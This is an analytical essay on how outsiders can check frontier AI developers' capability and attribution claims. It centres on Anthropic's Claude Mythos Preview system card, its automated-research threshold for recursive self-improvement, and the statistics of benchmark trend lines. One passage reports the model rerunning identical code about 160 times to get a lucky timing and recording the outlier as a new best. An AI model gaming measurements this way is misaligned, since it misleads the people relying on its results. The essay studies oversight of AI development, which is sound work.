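# Undisclosed training advances and the public checking of frontier AI capability claims

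## What is being claimed, and what is being withheld

An undisclosed training advance is an improvement in how a company builds its AI models, the details of which the company keeps to itself. The issue mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a few developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build at great expense. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests, capabilities and risks. Outsiders with access to the model can check some of these reports by running it. They are much less able to check an explanation of why the model improved, especially when the developer withholds its central fact.

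Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a jump above the company's earlier trend, attributes it to human researchers and withholds the details as "research-sensitive". There are very different kinds of evidence for these statements.

### How a model gets better

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a computer changes those numbers in tiny steps until the model predicts text well. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and work through problems.

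The most familiar way to get a better model is to train it with more computing power, or compute. Performance rises with compute along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws, and developers have relied heavily on them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. Developers can also improve a model through its training data. Anthropic describes the training material for Mythos Preview as a mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated.

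Better training methods give the same capability for less compute, or more capability for the same amount. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and it is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates from one family of Meta's Llama models that developers needed about 5 times less compute each year to reach a given capability, and from another family that they needed about 4 times less. The 95% intervals are 2 to 10 and 1 to 10, where 1 would mean no progress. The effects of better methods are also hard to separate from those of more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that many of the gains people credit to a stream of new ideas may come from the growth of compute itself. Two innovations account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the paper extrapolates, measured on a logarithmic scale.

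A developer can also improve what surrounds a trained model without changing the model itself. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls the results non-model gains. Some come from letting a model reason for longer before it answers, which uses more compute at the time of use instead of in training. With a new technique of this sort, a small open model from the Qwen family performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Other gains come from tools and scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tasks, lets it run programs and collects the results. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent built on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Access to restricted assets, such as classified data, can also improve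 results, though people outside the institutions that hold those assets cannot easily tell by how much.

Changing the scaffold a model runs in can raise its score more than switching to a newer model does. On one of Anthropic's tests of speeding up low-level code, the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, which is below the older model's best result.

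### Four statements in one announcement

An announcement of a surprising model tends to contain four statements, often within a paragraph or two:

1. The model scores X. This is a capability claim.
2. X is above the earlier trend. This is a trajectory claim, a statement about how fast the developer's models are improving compared with an earlier period.
3. The cause was Y. This is an attribution claim.
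4. People found Y without much help from AI. This is an attribution claim as well, but it concerns the origin of the research and not its effect on the model.

Some of the claims made about a release can be true while others are false. Suppose a company called Alder announces that its new model, Alder 4, solves 80% of the problems in a public test of software repair. Alder adds that this beats the company's trend, that a new training method explains the leap, and that its own researchers devised the method. Independent testers run the model and also get 80%, so the score is genuine. But Alder's three previous models, released six months apart, scored 50%, 60% and 70%, so Alder 4 continued the trend and there was no leap.

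In a variation of this example, Alder announces 90% and the testers confirm it. The model is then above the line, and its score needs an explanation. But Alder 4 also had four times the compute of its predecessor, and when Alder's engineers retrain with the old method on the bigger budget, they reach 89%. The new method added only one point, so Alder credited it with a gain that came mostly from compute.

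Alternatively, the old method may stall at 80% even on the bigger budget, in which case the new method did produce the extra ten points. But Alder's internal logs might show that Alder 3 proposed the idea, wrote the code and picked the winning version out of 400 overnight, while a researcher only approved the electricity use. Then every statement in the announcement would be true except the last one.

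Checking a benchmark score requires access to the model, and checking a trend requires a dated series of comparable scores. Testing the claimed cause requires knowing the training recipe and paying for a second training run, which almost no outsider can do for a frontier model. Tracing the origin of the idea means establishing who did what inside the company from logs, drafts and people's memories. Confirming the score therefore does very little to support the claims about trend, cause and origin, although in practice a verified benchmark result makes the whole announcement seem more credible. Anthropic separates the trend from its cause in the Mythos Preview system card, where it writes that its upward-bending trend "does not, on its own, tell us why".

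The words "without much help" are also suspect. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* covers a June 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models write more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. At a company like that, AI has contributed in some way to nearly every advance. A useful claim of human origin therefore has to mean something narrower, for instance that the researchers would have reached the idea at about the same time without the models. The people best placed to judge that counterfactual are the researchers whose work is in question.

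### What a developer keeps back

A research-sensitive detail is information about how a model was improved that a developer withholds because it would help others make the same improvement. A change to the learning procedure may well qualify, but a benchmark score does not, since it only describes what the model does. A failure may also qualify. If a developer spent six months on an approach that didn't work, a rival who knew this could avoid repeating it.

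Developers withhold other things for other reasons, and the reasons are easy to confuse. In law, a trade secret is broadly information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A customer list can be a trade secret without having any bearing on research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, groups trade secrets and training methods under intellectual property as a single ground for redaction. The policy does separate sensitivity from legal status in its formal process for outside review of risk reports, the company's periodic arguments about how much danger its models pose. Under that process, the company commits not to cut material from the reviewers' copy merely because it is sensitive. It may still cut material if sharing it would endanger the company's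 legal right to treat the information as confidential, which it expects to be uncommon.

Dangerous knowledge, such as a working protocol for making a dangerous virus, is harmful in a misuser's hands regardless of who discovered it or how much it is worth. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) distinguished this danger from commercial sensitivity. It removed some text because publication would make misuse more likely, and other text because the commercial cost of publishing it outweighed the benefit to the public. As worded, only the commercial reason requires the company to weigh the public's interest in knowing.

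Security information helps an attacker steal a model or defeat its protections. Anthropic says it left gaps in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a list of the company's safety goals, partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. It lists protecting intellectual property as a separate reason.

A redaction is a marked removal from a document, and it can be made for any of the reasons above. The Mythos Preview system card includes a table of the model's mistakes in which "[redacted]" replaces some technical details, so readers can see that something was removed and guess how much. In its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a risk report and to aim for a brief justification, though it warns that the justification will often be very general.

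But a developer does not need to redact what it never wrote down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's reviewers had no specific redactions to comment on, yet the case they were judging relied on non-public evidence. Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Even a strict rule about redactions does not cover that kind of evidence, and a research-sensitive detail can be left out of the public record in the same way, with no sign that it is missing.

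Training compute is probably the most important of the items that fit these definitions badly. A rival could learn from the total roughly how much to spend but almost nothing about what to do, so the figure is only weakly research-sensitive. It is commercially revealing, and Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from disclosing proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, from which a competent reader could estimate compute. The Mythos Preview system card's account of training gives no compute figure, and no bracket marks the omission. This is a serious loss for anyone testing an attribution claim, because the first rival explanation to rule out is that the developer simply trained a bigger model.

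A scaffold that makes a model much better at finding software flaws is research-sensitive because it is a recipe for improvement. It would also help criminals, and Goemans and colleagues point out that the recipe for a scaffold spreads freely once people know it. If a developer cites only safety as its reason for staying silent, outsiders can't tell whether commercial reasons alone would have been enough.

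Developers also withhold test questions. For one biology evaluation, Anthropic used unpublished RNA sequences and objectives so that no model could have seen them in training. Publishing them would spoil the test, but it would not show a rival how to improve a model or help an attacker. This is a good reason for secrecy that fits none of the categories, so it would be a mistake to treat everything a developer withholds as a secret method.

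### Why the cause matters for safety

A sudden gain in capability calls for care whatever produced it, but the cause affects what comes next. A developer that improved its model by buying four times the compute has to buy more to repeat the gain. If AI models did the research, the improved model may be a better researcher than the last, and so may speed up the development of its successor, which may do the same for the one after that. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its own successor with little human input.

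Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold meant to catch this early. The company will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much compute and their methods become 3 times as efficient, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, and since the gains compound, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

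Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier than doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in April to specify progress in aggregate AI capabilities, after readers noticed that the earlier wording could mean either. The company expects that, with other factors held constant, doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or hourly output, because each further unit of research effort yields less. Compute is also a bottleneck, since promising ideas need expensive trials at scale. These are the main reasons to doubt that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would run away quickly.

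Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), describes the more alarming possibility, in which automated research compounds into an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. On the illustrative baseline of ninefold a year, that is roughly three to ten and a half years of progress in one. The company calls even a doubling "a potential early warning". Its worries include an authoritarian state with a self-reinforcing lead, and models with dangerous goals doing much of the research. The commentator thinks even this list is too comforting, arguing that unbounded harm requires neither dangerous goals nor extreme acceleration.

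Applying a threshold of this kind depends heavily on the claim about what caused the gain. Two developers could report the same doubled pace, one from a huge new data centre and the other from automated research, and only the second would have crossed Anthropic's line. When a developer withholds the cause, outsiders cannot tell from the published record which case applies.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported signs of acceleration in its models' ability to carry out automated research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company still judged that it had not met the doubling threshold, but with less confidence than before. OpenAI watches for the same danger, listing "AI Self-improvement" as one of three risk categories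 in its *Preparedness Framework*. That month OpenAI placed new versions of two of its GPT-5.6 models below its "High" threshold in that category, but rated both High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

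## Anthropic's explanation of the jump in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. Anthropic's safety policy had not required that restriction, but it did require a judgement on whether the model had crossed the threshold for automated research. In the card, Anthropic summarises the relevant half of that threshold as, roughly, AI compressing two years of AI progress into one.

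Claude Mythos Preview scored above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic tracks its models with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a single score that combines results on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. On this index, its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the newest model precisely, so its score had wide error bars. Anthropic did not know whether later models would keep improving at this pace.

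Anthropic uses this measurement mainly to rule out the possibility that AI is speeding up progress. If progress has not sped up, AI is very unlikely to be accelerating it. A bend in the trend is much weaker evidence that AI is responsible, since a company can also go faster by hiring people or buying computers. Anthropic did find a bend, and it gave "four independent reasons" for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. Only its interviews with researchers are direct evidence about what caused the bend.

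### The interviews

Anthropic is confident that "the gains we can identify" came from human research. It interviewed the people involved to confirm that they had made the advances without significant aid from the earlier, less capable AI models available at the time. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details of the advance are research-sensitive.

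If the claim is true, earlier Claude models did not supply the idea behind the jump, and the jump is not a sign that AI has begun to improve itself. But the claim does not show that AI had little part in the work. Researchers who thought of the idea themselves may have used Claude to write the code, run the trials or handle their other tasks. Anthropic does not say what standard it uses to decide whether such help is "significant", or how much of the jump the identified gains explain. An advance that accounts for nine-tenths of the jump would nearly settle what caused it, but one that accounts for a third would leave most of the jump unexplained.

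A reader of the card can check almost none of this. Anthropic does not say how many people it interviewed, what it asked them or when the advance was made, and it does not mention comparing the answers with code histories or chat logs. Its explanation also changes within the card. In the opening summary, Anthropic attributes the gains to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D", which could include a larger training run. In the conclusion, it attributes them to "specific human research advances", a description that a larger training run alone would not fit.

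Anthropic adds that external reviewers have received more detail, and it refers readers to the card's section on external testing, which covers only what the model can do. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the model before release, and Anthropic took their findings into account. But the section does not name the reviewers who learned about the advance or say whether any of them agreed that people deserved the credit. This is the most serious gap in the account, because a named reviewer could have confirmed seeing the details and agreeing with Anthropic without revealing any research secret.

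Most of the section concerns an unpublished machine-learning problem that outside partners set for an early version of Mythos Preview. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, which the testers thought would take an experienced research engineer several days to a week. It also judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions, and the testers warned that the problem was unusually easy to verify. The result mostly concerns what Mythos Preview might contribute to later research, but it also counts slightly against Anthropic's explanation of the jump. The previous model, Opus 4.6, found two of the five insights, so an "earlier and less capable" model is not necessarily useless. However, Anthropic's researchers may have made their advance with a model weaker than Opus 4.6.

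The claim is still more likely true than false. Models were worse at research when the work took place, and a plainly false claim would have been risky because reviewers had the details. METR, which later spent eleven weeks inside the company, also judged that factors other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But in April the public had only the company's report of what its researchers had said about their own work.

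### The indirect arguments

Anthropic also argues from timing that, if AI did cause the bend, Mythos Preview was not the model responsible. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects whatever help earlier models gave in building it. Anthropic put the first version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it published the card, so the model's own effect on its successors had not yet appeared.

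The dates are public and the point about timing is correct, but it gives no reason to think that AI did not cause the bend. It is a fallback argument in case AI did, and it is not very reassuring. If weaker models had already doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic had crossed its threshold earlier without noticing, and it now had a stronger model doing the same work.

Anthropic's productivity argument is more useful. The company asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all. Their answers varied widely, and the geometric mean was about four times. Since progress rises more slowly than productivity, Anthropic estimates that a gain of this size multiplies overall progress by less than two, and that doubling progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If the estimate is right, earlier models are very unlikely to have doubled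 progress either, since they were weaker than Mythos Preview. But Anthropic does not publish the number of respondents or its estimate of how strongly progress responds to extra research output, and the conclusion depends on that estimate.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also doubts the fourfold figure. On its literal reading, Anthropic would be as well off if its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as many hours, including time spent in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post's author, who works on AI safety, considers a gain of that size very unlikely and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were real. A lower figure would help Anthropic's case by making an AI-driven doubling less likely. But it would also mean that staff misjudge how much AI helps them, and the interviews about the advance depend on the same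 kind of judgement. METR (2026) raised a similar worry in May about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Finally, Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of internal use there were several claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

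This is a good warning against taking such anecdotes at face value, including those that AI companies tell about themselves. But Anthropic does not describe any of the cases, or say how many there were or how far each claim was scaled back. It admits that looking only at positive claims biases the result. An inquiry that starts from reported AI successes will mostly scale them back, and it cannot detect AI help that nobody reported, such as help with an advance credited to a person. There is no sign that Anthropic reconstructed the timeline of the human advance with the same care. The cases also involve Mythos Preview's own work, so they reveal little about what produced the bend before it.

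### What the decision rested on

Anthropic writes that the biggest factor in its verdict was staff's extensive daily use of the model, rather than any of these arguments. The model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination under the policy, reached this view by talking to employees and watching how research was going. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not do so this time.

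The public evidence is better for the model's failings. In one session, a user asked the model to write a technical tutorial, requested fact-checks twice and still found errors afterwards. In another, the model was asked to make a program run faster. It ran about 160 further experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. Anthropic had several full-time staff working on problems like these for months and did not expect better prompting to fix them. The company chose the examples itself, so they do not show how common such failings are.

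A model may fall far short of replacing researchers and still speed up their work a great deal. Anthropic argues that so much talent and compute already goes into improving models that AI could dramatically accelerate progress only if it could fill many senior research roles or had extreme skills in a few core areas, and that staff would notice such skills. It considers anything else "unlikely by default". In its May review of the company's previous risk report, METR complained that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic does address this possibility in the April card, but it relies on an assumption about how research works and offers no measurement. The model's mistakes are good evidence that it cannot replace staff, but much weaker evidence about the pace of progress, where the undisclosed advance matters most. Anthropic held its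 overall conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### The explanation in later cards

The next two models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, provided no test of the explanation because they were less capable than Mythos Preview and so added no new point to the frontier trend. Anthropic applied its conclusion about Mythos Preview to both.

Mythos 5, announced on 9 June, advanced the frontier, scoring 161.3 on the AECI against 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview, though the error ranges overlapped widely. (Fable 5, the version for general use, is the same model with extra safeguards.) Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. The company argued that if the April bend had been the start of a compounding process, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line. It concluded that progress was continuing at its old rate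 from a higher starting point.

In April Anthropic was explaining a faster rate of improvement, but by June it was describing a single jump. We would expect a single jump from either a discovery or a one-time move to a larger class of model. The June reading is therefore evidence against a feedback loop, but it adds little to the case for human insight. Even as evidence against a loop, it relies on a single new model, two months later, with a large margin of error.

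The AI research section of the June card cites internal measures of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, but does not describe the advance or mention the interviews again. Anthropic says these measures show a meaningful acceleration, chiefly in engineering and less in research judgement, but well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. It withholds most of them "for competitive reasons", so outsiders cannot inspect most of this evidence, just as they could not inspect the evidence it replaced. The few it has published include a chart in *When AI builds itself* that shows engineers contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

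According to the same card, Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with filters meant to stop it from helping people build frontier models, because it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. That worry may also explain its silence about the April advance, since publishing it would presumably help those developers more than a chatbot's answers would. The card's short account of how the company trained Mythos 5 repeats April's almost word for word. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between that part of November's card for version 5.2 and the same part of earlier cards.

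Anthropic's statements about AI's contribution did change. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) explains that the comparison is with the same work done without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low and the model as well below its human researchers. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that the company warned in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the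 threshold.

None of this contradicts what Anthropic said in April. The company had warned that Mythos Preview's own contribution was still to come. People may have made the discovery behind the model, and the model and its successors may then have sped up what followed. If so, the April explanation was accurate, but it was reassuring for only about half a year.

### Mowshowitz's objections

Mowshowitz, who reviews Anthropic's system cards at length in a newsletter, thought in April that the company had made the jump sound more mysterious than it was. Mythos is larger than Opus or Sonnet, and in *Claude Mythos #3* Mowshowitz expected it to be more capable because of its size as well as the passage of time. On this view, Anthropic had "figured out how to usefully train a Mythos-size model". The model is not above trend for its size, but the renewed ability to increase model size is in effect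 a break in the trend.

Others doubted that the jump mattered beyond Anthropic. Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch's public index and found that Claude had risen above its own trend but progress across the industry had not accelerated. This was because Claude had moved from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that this analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz accepted the comparison but preferred to measure Claude against earlier Claude models. Mythos presumably shares the weaknesses that held those models back on the index, so catching up despite them is a real change.

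The best reply to the point about size is that a bigger model and a human discovery could together explain the jump. If larger models had previously disappointed, researchers may have discovered how to get better results from them. Anthropic's sentence about human research would then be true, but it would leave out the compute, without which the new method would have achieved little. Anthropic could clear this up by saying how well its old methods work at the new size, without describing the new ones.

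Criticism of Anthropic's explanation sharpened in November. The public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace afterwards, which was Anthropic's reading in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), argued that this reading fails once the unreleased models in METR's November report are included. They raise the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure in a recent card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, to about 1.9 times. Two days later Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, under a heading that accused the company of gaslighting its readers. Mowshowitz wrote in the same post that such decisions ultimately rest on "vibes", but granted that most of them turn out well.

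The data on the unreleased models are weaker evidence against the April account than against the June one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a large jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope after it is also 1.63 times as steep as before. This is a quick fit to a few points, but it shows that the new data do not rule out a one-time human discovery. The data do make it hard to argue that progress returned to its old rate afterwards.

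Anthropic's best defence on the threshold is that it was high and the evidence was uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, in a summary that Anthropic had the chance to edit, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Whether the model met the threshold depends largely on which version is applied. Anthropic's April test was whether AI by itself had doubled the pace of progress. The policy's July wording, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that the pace has doubled, or that the company expects it to, and that the doubling is plausibly attributable to automated research. METR's rough guesses were that the pace had about doubled and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier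 level, which fails the April test but could well pass the July one.

Mowshowitz has the stronger case on the July wording, which was in force. The company calls the threshold an early warning, and the warning would come late if the company had to be certain of the cause first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, four months before the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

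## How a capability trend is measured, and what outsiders can recompute

Anthropic's statement that its models had begun to improve faster depends on the slope of a line through a few scores. The company explained how it produced the scores and drew the line, but most of the underlying test results are private. Outsiders can follow the method and draw similar lines from public data, but they cannot recompute Anthropic's line from the original results.

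### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable. Strong recent models would all get close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Measuring a long trend therefore requires linking old, easy tests to new, hard ones.

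*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supplies the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on the same scale, much as examiners use item response theory to compare candidates who sat different papers. One formula predicts the score of a given model on a given benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

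C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The term α sets how steeply the score rises with capability, and is small for a benchmark whose tasks range from very easy to very hard. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%.

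Because the curve flattens near the top, easy tests measure strong models poorly. With α at 1, going from 50% to 51% takes about 0.04 units of capability, while going from 98% to 99% takes 0.7. One wrongly marked question in a hundred would hardly matter in the middle of the range, but at the top it could look like a real difference between two models.

The method estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, since none of them is known in advance. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope (α) at 1, predicts the scores, and adjusts these values to minimize the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

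Despite the gaps, two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third that shares a test with each. Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test, Q scores 88% on the same test and 27% on a hard one, and R scores 50% on the hard one. With α at 1 for both tests, Q is two units above P, the hard test is one unit above Q, and R is level with the hard test, so R is three units above P. But this comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q had trained on material resembling the hard test, its 27% would be too high, and the estimates of the hard test's difficulty and R's capability would be too low. Such errors tend to average out when models have many tests in common, and the paper leaves out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

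The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving α. The paper fixes the scale by using WinoGrande as a reference. Epoch AI's public index uses a more readable scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ratio of two slopes is a sensible thing to report because it stays the same when the scale is shifted or stretched.

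However, a ratio of slopes assumes that one point means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. On this view, a benchmark can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If a point above 150 were worth half as much as a point below it, a measured doubling of pace at that level would be no speed-up. The formula gives a point a fixed meaning in terms of tests, since each extra unit of C multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant. It is much less certain that a point has a fixed meaning in terms of research ability, or anything else people care about. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models that Epoch had tried on its own work. None of them, including the two that top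 the public index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that uses images. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data in which the second most important pattern, after general ability, was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. An index built mostly from coding tests would therefore overstate Claude's general ability.

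### Anthropic's version

Anthropic copied Epoch's procedure but changed the data. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, but its benchmarks are mostly internal. Only a few models and tests link the internal scores to the public ones. Anthropic therefore warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To avoid confusion, it added the separate name the day after publishing the system card.

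The thin link is a bigger problem for comparing Claude with its rivals than for measuring Claude's own progress. An error in the link, like an error in model Q's scores, shifts one half of the data up or down relative to the other, which could easily change whether Claude ranks ahead of GPT. It would have little effect on the slope of a line through Claude models alone, as long as the same internal tests covered the old and new models.

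The choice of tests matters more, and Anthropic calls it its greatest uncertainty. The company used the benchmarks its staff regularly track, which it calls their "natural" distribution, and acknowledged that this is itself a selection. The method weights each benchmark separately even when benchmarks overlap, so splitting one test into two similar halves nearly doubles its influence. A company that runs thirty coding tests and two history tests will get an index that mostly measures coding. Companies also tend to track the skills they are trying to improve.

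Anthropic calculated its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This is a reasonable test of how much a score depends on a few unusual benchmarks, but it cannot detect a bias that affects the whole collection, because every sample would share it.

### The slope ratio

Anthropic looks for a change in pace by fitting one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen break and another after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. It uses the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that did not beat all of its predecessors. It tried three breaks, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Its chart gives the slopes in points per year, so readers can easily recompute the ratio.

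| Where the break falls | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.6, with Mythos Preview 30 days later (illustration) | 15.7 | about 45 | about 2.9 |

Moving the break forward by one model, or about two and a half months, more than doubles the ratio. The early slope hardly changes because it is fitted to a long, fairly steady series. The difference comes from the later line, which is fitted to three models in one case and only two in the other.

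A line through two points cannot average out accidents of timing. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April, 61 days later. The gain over that period was about 11 points, a rate of 67.4 points a year. The last row of the table is a hypothetical in which Anthropic published identical results a month later, 91 days after Opus 4.6. The same gain would then amount to about 45 points a year, and the ratio would fall from 4.3 to about 2.9, even though the models would be the same. Release dates depend on safety testing, marketing and chip supply as well as research, and they often shift by a month.

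The scores can also vary. In November dprkay noticed that two unreleased models on METR's later AECI chart each share a date with a public model, and took each pair to be different versions of the same underlying system. The scores within each pair differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points. Subtracting that much from Mythos Preview's gain would lower the ratio from 4.3 to about 3.7.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how often this kind of measurement raises a false alarm. The researchers simulated models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope ratio passed a threshold, set at 2 for a doubling. With moderate noise, they could detect a doubling within two or three months if all models had sped up. When they simulated steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between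 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

These error rates do not carry over exactly to Anthropic's case, because the simulations used invented data for a whole industry and a computer chose the break, whereas Anthropic followed one company and tried three breaks. Still, the error rates are a good reason not to treat a ratio above 2 as proof. Under the paper's own rule, neither the lowest of Anthropic's ratios, 1.86, nor the largest break in the paper's real data would have counted as a doubling. That break came in April 2024, when the frontier slope across all developers rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95.

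In its own checks, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to test whether the ratio held up. It also refitted the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. That second check is the right one for this problem, but the company gives no figures from it. Its account of the first check is inconsistent. It calls the ratio relatively stable in one place but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and the method. The evidence supports an upward bend at Mythos Preview, but not any particular figure for its size.

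### What Opus 4.7 could add

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview card. In the Opus 4.7 card, the company drew a single line through eight frontier models ending with Opus 4.6, and the line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 lay about 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview lay about 5.8 points above it. That larger gap is about five months of progress at that rate, so the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early September.

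This is a better way to express the jump than a slope ratio because it doesn't divide by a short interval. It also suggests that the highest ratio was inflated. The old line climbs only about 2 points in 61 days. If Opus 4.6 had been exactly on that line, Mythos Preview would have gained about 8 points over Opus 4.6 instead of 11, and the ratio would be roughly three and a half. Opus 4.6 may have been below the line, which would make any slope starting from it look steeper, or Anthropic's estimates may have shifted between the two cards.

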